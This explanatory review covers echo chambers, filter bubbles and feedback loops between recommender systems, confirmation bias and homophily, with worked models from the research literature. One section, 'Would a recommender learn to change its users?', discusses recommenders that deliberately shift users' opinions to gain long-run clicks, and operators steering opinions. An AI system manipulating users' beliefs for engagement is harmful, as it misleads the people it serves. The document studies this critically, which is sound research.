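# How recommender systems, confirmation bias and homophily reinforce one another in online communities

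## The three mechanisms and the loop between them

Members of an online community often share a view, follow one another and seldom meet a good argument against it. Researchers usually explain this with three mechanisms. Recommender systems select or order posts by predicting what a user will engage with, so they show people more of what has held their attention before. Confirmation bias leads people to favour information that fits what they already believe. Homophily, the tendency for similar people to be connected more often than they would be by chance, surrounds them with others who share their beliefs.

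Each of these mechanisms could narrow what a person hears. A stronger claim is that they form a reinforcing feedback loop, in which a change in one affects the others and is amplified in return. Jiang, Karami and colleagues (2021) make this claim in their survey, *Mechanisms and Attributes of Echo Chambers in Social Media*. Their diagram shows recommender algorithms, confirmation bias, homophily and cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash) each strengthening the others. They call technology the main cause, but they don't compare effect sizes, so the diagram is a hypothesis and their ranking of the causes is an opinion.

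Trilling (2024), in *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, credits the legal scholar Cass Sunstein with popularising "echo chamber" in 2001 and the internet activist Eli Pariser with coining "filter bubble" in 2011.

### How a recommender learns from clicks

For example, a resident of a small town who wants to close the high street to cars might watch all of a clip about a city that did so. The next day, her feed has three more clips on car-free streets. The software can choose them using its record of what she watched, so nobody at the platform needs to know her opinion.

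X, formerly Twitter, gives outsiders an unusually good look at this machinery, because the company released the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reported. The feed draws candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. A model then takes the user's past engagement and predicts, for each candidate, how likely she is to perform each of fifteen actions. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists them: likes, replies, reposts, clicks and time spent on the post are there, and so are blocks, mutes and reports, which count as negative signals. According to xAI's *X algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code, the final score is a weighted combination of these predictions. In symbols,

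score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅,

where each p is the predicted probability of an action and each w is the weight that X gives it. The user reacts to what the ranking puts in front of her, her reactions join her history, and the next predictions start from there. The same records also serve as training data, so users' choices shape the model that shapes their later choices, a point that *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) takes as its starting place. X is not eccentric in this. When Twitter published an earlier version of its code, Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, described it as standard engagement prediction, of the kind most major platforms use.

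The fifteen actions do not include agreement, so a resident's furious reply to a motorist's post still counts as a reply and may bring the resident more posts from motorists. A feed ranked by engagement therefore drifts towards posts that people agree with only to the extent that they engage mostly with such posts. Even then, the feedback loop can broaden an individual's choices. In the simulated online shops of *A Simulation Framework*, it broadened what each customer bought while concentrating total demand on a small set of items. Shopping differs greatly from politics, but the result is a reason not to assume that a recommender which learns from its users must narrow their choices.

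Platforms use such predictions to recommend content and links. Content recommendation chooses which posts a user sees, without changing who is connected to whom. Link recommendation changes the network of ties by suggesting accounts to follow or befriend.

### Seeking and weighing

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor what one already believes. Seeking and interpreting affect the loop differently and have separate names.

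Selective exposure means choosing to read, click or follow what agrees with one's views. The resident sees two headlines, one about fewer accidents after a street closure and one about failing shops, and opens the first. Biased assimilation means giving agreeable evidence more weight than disagreeable evidence after seeing both. On another day she reads both articles. She accepts the accident figures but notices that the shop survey covered only six weeks and came from a traders' association. Her objection may be sound, but she is biased because she didn't look for flaws in the accident figures too.

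A platform can reduce selective exposure by showing people a balanced set of posts. This doesn't prevent biased assimilation, which starts only after people have read the posts. Selective exposure also shows up directly in the clicks the recommender learns from, while biased assimilation affects that data only when it changes what a person does next.

### Three sources of similarity

*Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), the standard review of homophily, defines it as a higher rate of contact between similar people than between dissimilar ones. Some of this would occur by chance, since members of a large majority would mostly befriend each other even if everyone chose friends at random. McPherson and colleagues call that much baseline homophily and anything beyond it inbreeding homophily. They report that in the United States, only 8% of adults who named at least two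 people with whom they discussed important matters named anyone of another race, less than one seventh of what random choice would produce. They also separate status homophily (age, race, education) from value homophily (attitudes and beliefs), and note that shared values often derive from shared status. Echo chambers involve value homophily, though much of it may result from who people meet through their jobs and neighbourhoods.

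Connected people can be similar for three reasons. The resident may follow other campaigners because they agree with her, which network researchers call choice homophily. She may also meet them at the cycling club or through friends, without any preference for people who agree with her, which is usually called induced homophily. Or a neighbour who had no view on the high street may come to share hers after reading her posts for a year, in which case the tie came before the similarity.

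Even with good records, it is hard to tell how far people choose similar friends and how far they simply meet similar people. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, followed ties in a large university community over time. Very similar pairs formed new ties more often than average, but mutual friends and shared settings heavily restricted whom people could choose. *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018) models how preference and introductions through friends combine. In a network with two equal groups, where 70% of everyone's ties are within their own group, a friend of a friend belongs to one's own group with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, against 0.5 for a random stranger. A person with no preference who makes friends through friends will therefore still end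 up with more friends from their own group. Introductions alone would let the division fade, because 58% is less than 70%, but they can amplify even a modest preference for one's own group. Asikainen and colleagues estimate that such amplification could account for up to about 60% of the apparent preference for one's own party in a network of political blogs. The upper figure assumes that every new tie comes through a mutual contact.

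By contrast, *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (2022) reports that, in several well-studied models, ties between friends of friends reduce segregation where homophily is present. The disagreement may be partly due to the choice of baseline, because a person's friends of friends are a more mixed group than their friends but less mixed than strangers.

Influence is even harder to isolate. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, ask whether Ian would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, or because the two became friends through a shared love of roller coasters, which reflects a taste for thrills that also leads people to jump off bridges. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if some unrecorded trait affects both who becomes friends and how they behave,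 observation alone cannot separate influence from selection without strong extra assumptions. An echo chamber in which similar accounts follow each other could therefore result from people choosing similar people, meeting similar people or changing one another's minds.

### Five outcomes that people confuse

*Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns different levels to three terms that writers often use interchangeably. A "filter bubble" concerns what reaches a person, an "echo chamber" concerns a community and its ties, and "polarization" concerns a whole population. Separating segregation from polarization, and polarized opinions from polarized feelings, brings the number of outcomes to five, each of which can occur without the other four.

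An echo chamber is a group whose members have ties mainly with like-minded people and hear mainly views they share. Forty gardeners on an email list who are all convinced that tap water ruins tomatoes are an echo chamber, even though no algorithm selects their mail, their social lives are otherwise ordinary, and they have no rival group to hate.

A filter bubble is a narrowed supply of information that personalised selection produces, with or without a social group. A man who follows nobody is in a filter bubble if his video app has gradually filled with one political side's clips about crime, even if he does not believe them.

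Segregation is the division of a network into groups with few ties or shared audiences between them. Segregated groups can still hold the same spread of opinions. For example, two language communities in one city might read different newspapers and rarely befriend each other, but if opinions are spread the same way in both, everyone hears the full range of views within their own community.

Opinion polarization occurs when opinions move towards opposite extremes. A town can split into fierce supporters and opponents of the high street scheme even though the two sides share offices, families and a local paper, and get along well enough.

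Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and how warmly they feel towards the other. Supporters of two parties can detest each other even when the parties have nearly identical programmes and the supporters work together and read the same news.

The separation also matters for measurement. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) track three quantities in their simulated network: how strongly ties connect people with similar opinions, how divided opinions are across the population, and how uniform opinions are in each person's surroundings. They point out that people can have uniform surroundings without the network being segregated, and that a segregated network does not guarantee a polarized population. In their model, either segregation or polarization can come first.

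This literature often uses two statistics, assortativity and modularity. Assortativity is the correlation, across all ties, between the traits of the two people each tie connects. It is 1 when every tie connects people with the same trait and 0 when people mix at the level of chance. Modularity is the share of ties that fall within groups minus the share expected if the same people, each with the same number of ties, had formed them at random. If two groups have equal numbers of ties and 80% of all ties fall within groups, assortativity is 0.6 and modularity is 0.3.

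### From engagement to belief and back

Definitions this careful are rare, and Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, think the popular terms can't be salvaged. The definitions of "filter bubble" they collect include Pariser's "unique universe of information for each of us", a fall in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time, and a group of people who prefer to talk among themselves, which involves no algorithm. The measures vary as much. One team computed disagreement between neighbours in a simulated network; another took the share of a person's news visits over four weeks that went to sites of the opposite slant; a third averaged the slant of videos that YouTube recommended. Someone who gets lopsided YouTube recommendations but reads the other side's news sites every morning would be in a bubble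 by the third measure but not by the second.

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered 129 studies, of which 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 gave mixed results and 26 gave little or no support. The results varied by method: studies of who connects with whom tended to find echo chambers, while studies of people's whole media diet tended not to.

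Stray and colleagues propose to drop the metaphors and study three variables: what a user engages with, what she is shown and what she thinks. These form a causal loop. What she engages with affects what the recommender shows her, which affects what she thinks, which in turn affects what she engages with. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that Pariser described an early version of this idea in his book, where he called it a "you loop" and compared it to reverb from an amplifier.

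The mechanisms correspond fairly closely to these steps. Engagement ranking, the only one that the platform's engineers control, is the step from what a reader engages with to what she is shown. Selective exposure is the step from what she thinks to what she engages with. Biased assimilation alters the step from what she is shown to what she thinks, because agreeable posts move her further than disagreeable posts move her back.

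The framework also requires checking whether anyone's thinking changes, which much research skips. Showing that a feed is one-sided does not establish a loop, because its readers may think what they would have thought anyway. Stray and colleagues judge that each step has support in some setting, though the effects are often small and depend on context. They note a lack of research that measures every step on the same scale. For example, a finding that YouTube offers more partisan videos to a bot that watches them cannot simply be combined with a finding that cable news shifts a few votes to estimate the strength of the whole loop.

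Stray and colleagues sketch a proper test, using violent extremism on a video platform as the example. Researchers would first build a classifier that rates how extreme a video is. "Engaged" would be the probability that a user watches at least two minutes of a video, given its extremity and its position in the feed. "Shown" would be the average extremity of the recommended videos, and "thought" would be a score on a questionnaire about sympathy for violent radicalisation. Three experiments on real users, running for perhaps six months, would then each change one variable and measure the next. Stray and colleagues add that, for ethical reasons, researchers should perhaps only make feeds less extreme than usual.

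In this scheme, following an account is one more kind of engagement. For the study of communities it deserves a loop of its own, because that is where homophily enters. What a person thinks affects whom she follows, and whom she follows affects what she is shown. The two circles are:

- the engagement loop: shown → thought → engaged with → shown;
- the tie loop: shown → thought → followed → shown.

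A follow keeps supplying posts until the user undoes it, whereas a click is only one entry in a long history. The tie loop would run even without engagement ranking, on a chronological feed that shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. It also affects other people, because the resident's new contacts see her posts too. With link recommendation, the platform may have proposed the contact because the two users behave similarly, and Trilling concedes that it is then impossible to separate the human part from the algorithmic part.

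### How much a loop adds

Whether a loop matters depends on its loop gain, the fraction of a change that returns after one trip around the loop. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any real platform.

Suppose that some outside event, a bad accident on the high street for instance, tilts a user's feed by 1 unit towards one side. If the loop gain is g, the first trip adds g, the second adds g², and so on. For any g between 0 and 1 the total settles at

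1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

Suppose that a tilt of 1 in what users see shifts their opinions by 0.5, and that a shift of 1 in their opinions tilts what they see by 0.8 through their clicks. This engagement loop has a gain of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so on its own it amplifies an initial tilt of 1 to 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7. If the tie loop has the same 0.5 effect on opinions, and a shift of 1 in opinions tilts what users see by another 0.8 through whom they follow, that loop on its own also amplifies a tilt of 1 to about 1.7.

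When both loops run, the gains of the steps within each loop still multiply, but the gains of the two loops add, because both pass through the same step from shown to thought. Each trip now returns 0.4 through clicks and 0.4 through follows, for a total gain of 0.8, and the push grows to 1/0.2, or 5. Measuring each loop separately and adding the two extra effects would have predicted about 2.3, which illustrates the worry that the mechanisms reinforce one another. If each loop had a gain of 0.5, the total would be 1 and the push would keep growing without settling, although either loop alone would only double it.

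By the same arithmetic, a loop can have little effect even when there is evidence for every step. If the three steps have strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, a large enough experiment would detect each one. But the loop gain is only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the loop adds about 5% to the initial change in the feed.

The effect also takes time to build. With a gain of 0.8, the push has grown to only 2.44 after two trips around the loop, about half its final size, so a strong loop could look moderate in a short study.

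Trilling notes that the usual filter bubble model, if extrapolated, implies that everybody will radicalise within a short time, yet the technology has been around for years and most people have not radicalised. He gives three reasons why reinforcing loops need not run away. First, some loops dampen change, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating down. A user who tires of near-identical posts clicks on something else, and the recommender shows fewer of them. In the linear example, adding such a loop with a gain of −0.4 to the other two would reduce the multiplier from 5 to 1.7. Second, effects level off instead of staying linear, because attitudes can become only so extreme and people have only so many hours in a day. Third, friends, family and events continue to influence people from outside the loop. Trilling does not think this makes the loops harmless, and he mentions the Rohingya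 genocide in Myanmar and the 2021 attack on the United States Capitol as cases that observers have linked to social media dynamics. But he thinks it is unsound to infer how feeds ordinarily behave from such failures.

### Creating an echo chamber and sustaining one

A loop can create an echo chamber from a mixed population, or it can sustain one that something else created, such as party politics, geography or a local quarrel. Sustaining one is easier. In the linear example, loops with gains of 0.8 and 0.4 could not produce a lasting tilt from nothing, but they can preserve some of an existing tilt after the outside push stops. After five trips, a third of the tilt remains with a gain of 0.8, and about 1% remains with a gain of 0.4.

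Researchers need different tests to find out what creates an echo chamber and what sustains it. They can use a model that starts with random ties and opinions to test whether the mechanisms could create one. To test whether a recommender is sustaining one, they can switch it off in an established community, though the result only covers the weeks the experiment lasts. If nothing changes, the recommender may still have helped to build the community years earlier.

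Unlike a linear loop, a network can also settle into different stable states depending on where it began. In the model of Asikainen and colleagues, this can happen even with the same preferences when most new ties come through mutual contacts. Making people less choosy about their ties afterwards may then fail to undo a division that their earlier choosiness produced. The model holds each person's group fixed, which suits gender better than opinion, but Asikainen and colleagues expect the pattern to carry over to traits that change. If it does, the longer a network has had to settle, the larger an intervention has to be to shift it.

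## Models of a biased user and a learning recommender

The simplest version of the engagement loop has one user, one recommender and no friends. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled it in a form that algebra can largely solve. A woman reads a news site about a single issue. Each article either supports one side (position +1) or opposes it (position −1), and her opinion is a number between −1 and +1. After each article it becomes

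new opinion = α × prejudice + β × old opinion + γ × article position.

The user's prejudice is her initial opinion, and it continues to influence her at every step. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1, so her new opinion is a weighted average of her initial opinion, her current opinion and what the site has just shown her.

She clicks on an article with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × opinion × article position.

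A committed supporter therefore clicks on every supporting article and no opposing one, while someone with no opinion clicks on half of each kind. The model represents confirmation bias as this selective exposure.

The recommender has no access to her opinion. It starts by showing her one article from each side and then tracks what share of each side's articles she clicks on. It mostly shows her articles from the side with the higher share. With a small probability, 5% in most of the simulations, it shows her one from the other side instead, in case her interests have changed.

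### A worked example

Rossi and colleagues often use weights of 0.2 for prejudice, 0.7 for memory and 0.1 for the latest article. Suppose the resident starts as a mild supporter of closing the high street to cars, with an opinion of 0.2. One supporting article moves her to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, and a second moves her to about 0.34. If she sees nothing but supporting articles, the steps get smaller and her opinion settles at

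(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 0.47.

Her click rate rises from 0.60 to about 0.73. With an even mix of articles, the effects of the two sides cancel out, and her average opinion settles at 0.04/0.3, or about 0.13, which is milder than where she began. The weight on memory affects only how fast her opinion settles. With a weight of 0.7, it almost reaches its final value within ten articles.

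The same formula gives her average opinion and click rate for recommenders that show the less-clicked side at other rates, provided that supporting articles are the more-clicked side.

| Share of articles from the less-clicked side | Average opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 73.3% |
| 5% | 0.43 | 69.5% |
| 20% | 0.33 | 60.0% |
| 50% | 0.13 | 50.0% |

In this model, confirmation bias affects only what the user clicks. Every article she is shown moves her opinion with the same weight, whether or not she agrees with it or opens it, so there is no biased assimilation. If the recommender always showed her an even mix of articles, her clicks would have no effect on her opinion. They affect it only because the recommender uses them to skew the mix. Rossi and colleagues chose this set-up to isolate the recommender's contribution. They consider it conservative because her opinion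 would shift further if only the articles she opened could influence her.

Their formula also splits the gain in clicks into two parts. With 5% of articles from the other side, the resident clicks on 69.5% of articles, compared with 50% for a random feed. Of the extra 19.5 percentage points, 6 come from matching the opinion she would have held if she had seen an even mix, and 13.5 come from the change in her opinion.

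The recommender can also end up favouring the wrong side. About one time in six, she will click on the first opposing article and skip the first supporting one, and the recommender will then favour opposing articles. Often this corrects itself. But if enough opposing articles arrive first, they push her opinion below zero, and from then on she does click on them more often. Her opinion settles at about −0.17, so she mildly opposes the scheme she used to support. With these weights, a reversal like this can happen to anyone who starts between −0.45 and 0.45. It could not happen to the resident if the recommender gave the less-clicked side more than 30% of the feed.

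Someone who starts with no opinion ends up at either +0.3 or −0.3, depending on a few early clicks, so this loop can divide people who began alike. The division would fade if the site switched to an even mix of articles. About ten of them would bring the resident back to 0.13, because her prejudice keeps pulling her opinion toward it. This pull also limits how extreme she can become.

### Interests without an anchor

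Two influential models from the following years had no such anchor and produced more dramatic results. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represented a user's interest in each item as a number that could take any value. They asked when repeated showings would drive that number arbitrarily far from its starting point, which they call degeneration. In the rule they simulate, a click changes interest in an item by a fixed amount, and ignoring the item changes it by the same amount in the other direction. When clicks raise interest, a user whose interest is 0 is equally likely to move up or down. At an interest of 1 she clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises on average, which makes further clicks more likely. At −1 her interest falls in the same way.

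Jiang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, interest in an item degenerates if the recommender keeps showing it. In the weaker version, interest only has to exceed any given bound at some time. Given unlimited time, a rare run of chance changes in one direction will make this happen even if interest usually drifts back to the middle. To prove that interest moves away and never returns, they also assume a steady average push outwards, which is a much stronger assumption about people.

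If users do behave like this, the recommender controls only how fast their interests degenerate. In simulations with 100 items, shown five at a time, two standard learning algorithms soon narrowed their recommendations to about five items. Interests drifted most slowly when items were chosen at random, but they still drifted. Exploration, which means occasionally showing items other than the current favourites, generally slows degeneration. But a little random noise sped it up for a recommender that already had exact information about the user's interests, because the noise helped it find the items whose appeal grew fastest.

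Jiang and colleagues found that the best remedy was to combine continual exploration with a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item has to be recommended endlessly. This is less reassuring for opinions than for films, because an "item" in their models can also be a category, and a thousand new articles against cars still belong to one category. Their tests on records of film ratings were inconclusive, and the results depended on how they measured interest.

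Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a reaction to one video to predict reactions to similar ones. They studied matrix factorisation, a common technique that describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers. One number might measure how romantic a film is, and the matching number for a user how much she likes romance. The recommender multiplies each pair of matching numbers and adds the results to score the film for that user, so a click on one romantic film raises the scores of others.

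Kalimeris and colleagues assume that a user likes an item slightly more than the system predicts if its predicted score is positive, and slightly less if it is negative. When the system corrects its description of her, her true preferences are again slightly stronger than described. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium is a description with no preferences, and that this equilibrium is unstable. From any other start, each update on average strengthens the preferences in the description, which they call preference amplification. The proof is sound, but its conclusion is close to the assumption, since they define a user's true liking as the system's prediction plus a little more in the same direction. They leave open how fast the preferences would grow.

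In their simulations, a user with an initial leaning towards a problematic type of content saw more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of items. This happened because clicks on ordinary items that resembled the problematic content raised its score too.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommender, with 37,000 users in each group. It concerned videos with borderline nudity that the platform's rules allowed. When these made up more than 25% of what a user in the treatment group saw, averaged over a week, the researchers multiplied the videos' scores by 0.1. Those users saw progressively fewer of the videos than the control group, and their overall interaction with content rose by up to 2%. So reducing exposure did not reduce engagement, at least for three weeks. But the experiment did not measure whether exposure had strengthened anyone's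 taste for the videos, the step the theory depends on, and it did not study opinions.

### Recommenders as control systems

Researchers have used control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, to analyse these loops. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, treat the user as a system with an internal state (her opinion), an input (what the platform shows her) and an output (what she clicks on). A designer can then ask which sequence of posts works well over months, instead of which post will get the next click.

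In their illustration, which removes the anchor, each opinion lies between 0 and 1 and moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each recommended post. The recommender shows posts at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and posts at 0 to everyone else. If the fraction is one tenth, two people who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach 0.98 and 0.02 after thirty posts. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, people who started that close to neutral would stay moderate.

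To counteract this, the platform can replace some of the posts with random ones. De Pasquale and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100 users over 30 steps and found that more randomness lowered both polarization and engagement. But randomness has a limited effect. If 20% of posts are random, the feed of a user on the upper side still averages 0.9, and her opinion moves toward that value unless chance carries her across the middle. They expect better results from a ranking that guarantees each viewpoint a minimum of exposure and fills that quota with posts that suit the user in other ways. For example, a resident who loves cycling podcasts might get an episode in which a cyclist interviews a worried shopkeeper.

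The trade-off between engagement and diversity also depends on the assumption that people engage only with what they agree with, which De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A model of outrage needs to include angry clicks and also a different rule for persuasion. In the existing model, every post pulls the reader towards it, so if angry clicks led the recommender to show her more posts from the other side, she would slowly come to agree with them.

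A community can also become uniform without anyone changing their mind, if the recommender affects who stays. In another example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform has 495 users from one group and 505 from another. In each round, each member of the first group has a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation, and each member of the second has a 50% chance. Those who receive nothing leave, and newcomers replace them in proportion to the groups' current shares, which is a crude form of homophily. On average, the first group falls to about 470 users after one round and to about 11% of the platform after twenty.

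A platform might instead try to move people towards an opinion by recommending it to everyone. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, modelled this case with users who also influence one another. In their model, a recommendation has less effect the further it is from a person's own opinion. This is closer to biased assimilation than anything in the models above. They found that the community is bistable above a certain strength of recommendation, meaning that it has two stable states and its starting opinions determine which one it reaches.

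In Grünter and colleagues' main example, opinions run from −1 to 1 and the threshold is about 0.78. If the platform recommends 0.5, everyone ends up at 0.5. If it recommends 0.9, a community that starts above about 0.55 moves to 0.9, but one that starts below that level ends up near 0.05, further from 0.9 than if the platform had recommended 0.5. This result depends on their assumption that rejecting a recommendation pulls a person's opinion towards neutrality. If rejection left opinions unchanged, everyone would creep towards the recommended value and the second resting point, near 0.05, would disappear. The finding concerns a constant message sent to everyone, so it doesn't directly apply to feeds that follow each user's clicks.

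### Narrower diets and more similar people

The models so far describe how one person's diet or opinion changes. Whether people become more alike is a separate question, though writers often treat the two as one. If one man's feed shrinks to chess and his neighbour's to gardening, each has a narrower diet, but they have less in common. If both instead start watching the same fifty varied programmes, they become more alike while their diets broaden. An echo chamber would need people to grow more similar within groups but not across them, so a whole population becoming more alike is closer to the opposite of segregation.

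Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose preferences never changed. Each user chose one new item at a time, based on its appeal and its place in the list. An item in tenth place had to be more than six times as appealing as the top item to be chosen over it. Clicks therefore depend on the ranking as well as the user's preferences. A system that ignores this will treat the effects of its earlier rankings as preferences and recommend the same items to similar users.

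Chaney and colleagues measured the overlap between the items chosen by each user and by the most similar other user, and compared it with the overlap under a recommender that knew everyone's true preferences. The excess overlap was small and soon faded when a system was trained only once, but it kept growing, with no additional benefit to users, when the system was retrained at every step. All the systems except random recommendation had this effect, and they also made the choices of randomly paired users more alike. Users whose choices converged most with those of similar users tended to benefit least from the items they chose. Nobody's preferences changed, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar preferences.

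Work on shopping and music has looked at both outcomes together. In the simulated shops of *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, individual choices became broader but overall demand became more concentrated, which researchers call the "diversity paradox". *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, revises that account. It started from the purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music service Last.fm, then simulated two years of further choices under eight recommendation algorithms, each retrained monthly. The adoption rate set how often users chose from the recommended list, from never to always. Otherwise they chose from a mix of popular items, their own old favourites and things they had never tried.

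At the end of the two years, users who followed recommendations more often had spread their choices more evenly, which matches the first half of the paradox. The effect was clear for music and mild for shopping. On Amazon, demand also became more concentrated. Under one algorithm, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all items sell equally, rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Three algorithms more than doubled the average overlap between customers' purchases. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by 15% at most, and under one algorithm it fell slightly.

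When Barlacchi and colleagues tracked simulated users over time, individual diversity declined at every adoption rate, and they conclude that the apparent broadening is illusory. That conclusion seems too strong, because diversity also declined among users who never followed a recommendation. Their decline was presumably due in part to the model having them return so often to old favourites. Comparing adoption rates at the same moment isolates the recommender's effect, and in that comparison it still broadened the range of what most users consumed.

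The measure of individual diversity also needs careful interpretation. Barlacchi and colleagues use the Gini coefficient of how often a person has consumed each item in her history. A customer who has bought five things once each scores 0, the most diverse score possible, and a longer history with some repeat purchases will usually look less diverse even if her habits have stayed the same. The measure also ignores how many different items she has tried. Barlacchi and colleagues note that one algorithm's apparent gain in diversity on Last.fm came from listeners spreading their attention over artists they already knew.

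### Would a recommender learn to change its users?

Rossi and colleagues' recommender changes the resident's opinion as a side effect of trying to get the next click. A recommender that maximised clicks over months might select posts because of how they would change her. This would require only that changing users increases clicks and that the software can learn how to do it, not anything like human intention.

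In the model of Rossi and colleagues, a recommender can sometimes gain clicks by deliberately changing a user's opinion. Suppose it has settled on the wrong side, so that the resident's opinion is −0.17 and she clicks on 57.5% of her articles. If it switched to supporting articles, she would at first click on only 42% of them. But each one would move her opinion, and by the third she would be clicking more often than before the switch, on the way to about 70%. A recommender that uses only past click rates may never make this switch, while one that plans ahead would give up a few clicks to make it. In this case, changing her opinion would return her to the side she was on when she arrived.

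One of the recommenders that Jiang and colleagues simulated ignores what the user currently likes and always shows the items that shift her interest fastest. In their model, this maximises long-run clicks and also produces the fastest degeneration of all the recommenders they tried. However, they gave this recommender the speed at which each interest grows, so their result does not show that a system could learn this strategy from ordinary click records.

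Grünter and colleagues show how efficiently an operator could steer everyone toward a particular opinion. The best policy in their model recommends something slightly beyond each person's current position, about 0.35 to someone at 0 and about 0.68 to someone at 0.5. It brings everyone to the target from any starting point and requires planning only the next step. However, the operator must measure each person's opinion and estimate cautiously how readily people reject distant views, because the policy can fail if the operator overestimates their openness.

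Recommenders that learn by reinforcement, adjusting their whole policy to later rewards, are the most likely to find such strategies. De Pasquale and colleagues describe them as largely experimental and not yet in wide use, and note that sparse data and delayed feedback make it hard to optimise for long-term outcomes. The gain from planning also depends on the anchor. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, planning adds little once the recommender has found the right side, because the resident's prejudice limits how far any feed can move her. Without an anchor, as in the model of Jiang and colleagues, a recommender can keep raising a user's interest until she clicks on almost everything it shows her.

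## Models of biased people in a changing network

Most of the users in those models saw a feed but had no ties to one another. Another family of models puts people in a network, where each person hears the opinions of their neighbours, the people they have ties with. In the classic version, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions.

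Take four people whose opinions run from 0 (full opposition to closing the high street) to 1 (full support). The resident stands at 0.9, a fellow campaigner at 0.7, a shopkeeper at 0.3 and a motorist at 0.1. Homophily appears in the weights: each person gives 45% to their own opinion, 45% to their ally's and 5% to each of the two opponents'. After one round the resident's opinion is

0.45 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.74.

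Her fellow campaigner is also at 0.74, and the other two are at 0.26. The gap between the two sides has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.48. Each further round leaves 80% of it, so after eleven rounds less than a tenth of the original gap remains. If each side gave 99% of its weight to itself, each round would leave 98% of the gap. The gap would still shrink, but it would take 114 rounds to fall below a tenth of its original size. An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so nobody becomes more extreme than the most extreme person was at the start.

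Golub and Jackson (2008), in *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks*, worked out this slowdown for large random networks. For two equal groups whose members have a share s of their ties within their own group, the time to near-agreement among n people is roughly proportional to

log n / log(1/(2s − 1)).

The term 2s − 1 equals 0.8 or 0.98 in the example. The number of ties does not affect how fast people reach agreement, so someone with nine friends in her own group and one outside it gets there no faster if she has eighteen and two. Homophily does not slow down news that people pass on to everyone they know, because it changes who is close to whom but not the average distance between people. Golub and Jackson point out that software that helps people find others like themselves could therefore speed up news and slow down agreement.

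Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, prove more generally that repeated averaging never increases disagreement, however homophilous the network is. They measure disagreement as the sum of squared differences of opinion across ties, weighted by the strength of each tie. People who never change their minds can make disagreement persist, but they can't increase it. So if homophily does drive people apart, they must be doing something other than averaging opinions.

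### Weighing evidence unevenly

Dandekar and colleagues propose biased assimilation. In their rule, a person with opinion x whose neighbours hold an average opinion s moves to

new x = xᵇs / (xᵇs + (1 − x)ᵇ(1 − s)),

where b is the strength of her bias. She multiplies her neighbours' support for each side by her own support for that side, raised to the power b. (The full rule also lets her put weight on her current opinion, which slows the change without reversing it.) The rule is easier to follow in odds, x/(1 − x):

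new odds = (old odds)ᵇ × s/(1 − s).

Suppose the resident's opinion is 0.8, or odds of 4, and her neighbours are evenly split, so the last factor is 1. With no bias (b = 0), her opinion moves to 0.5. With b = 0.5, her odds fall to 2 and her opinion to 0.67. With b = 1, her opinion doesn't change, and with b = 2, her odds rise to 16 and her opinion to 0.94. Balanced evidence therefore moderates opinions when b is below 1 and hardens them when b is above 1. Dandekar and colleagues designed the rule to reproduce a laboratory finding of such hardening.

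They then put equally biased people on two "islands" of equal size. Everyone on one island starts with the same opinion above 0.5, and everyone on the other starts with its mirror image. Homophily, h, is the probability of a tie to someone on one's own island divided by the probability of a tie to someone on the other. The outcome depends on b and h:

- if b is below 2/(h + 1), both islands end up at 0.5;
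- if b is between 2/(h + 1) and 1, they settle at two different opinions short of the extremes;
- if b is 1 or more, one island goes to 1 and the other to 0.

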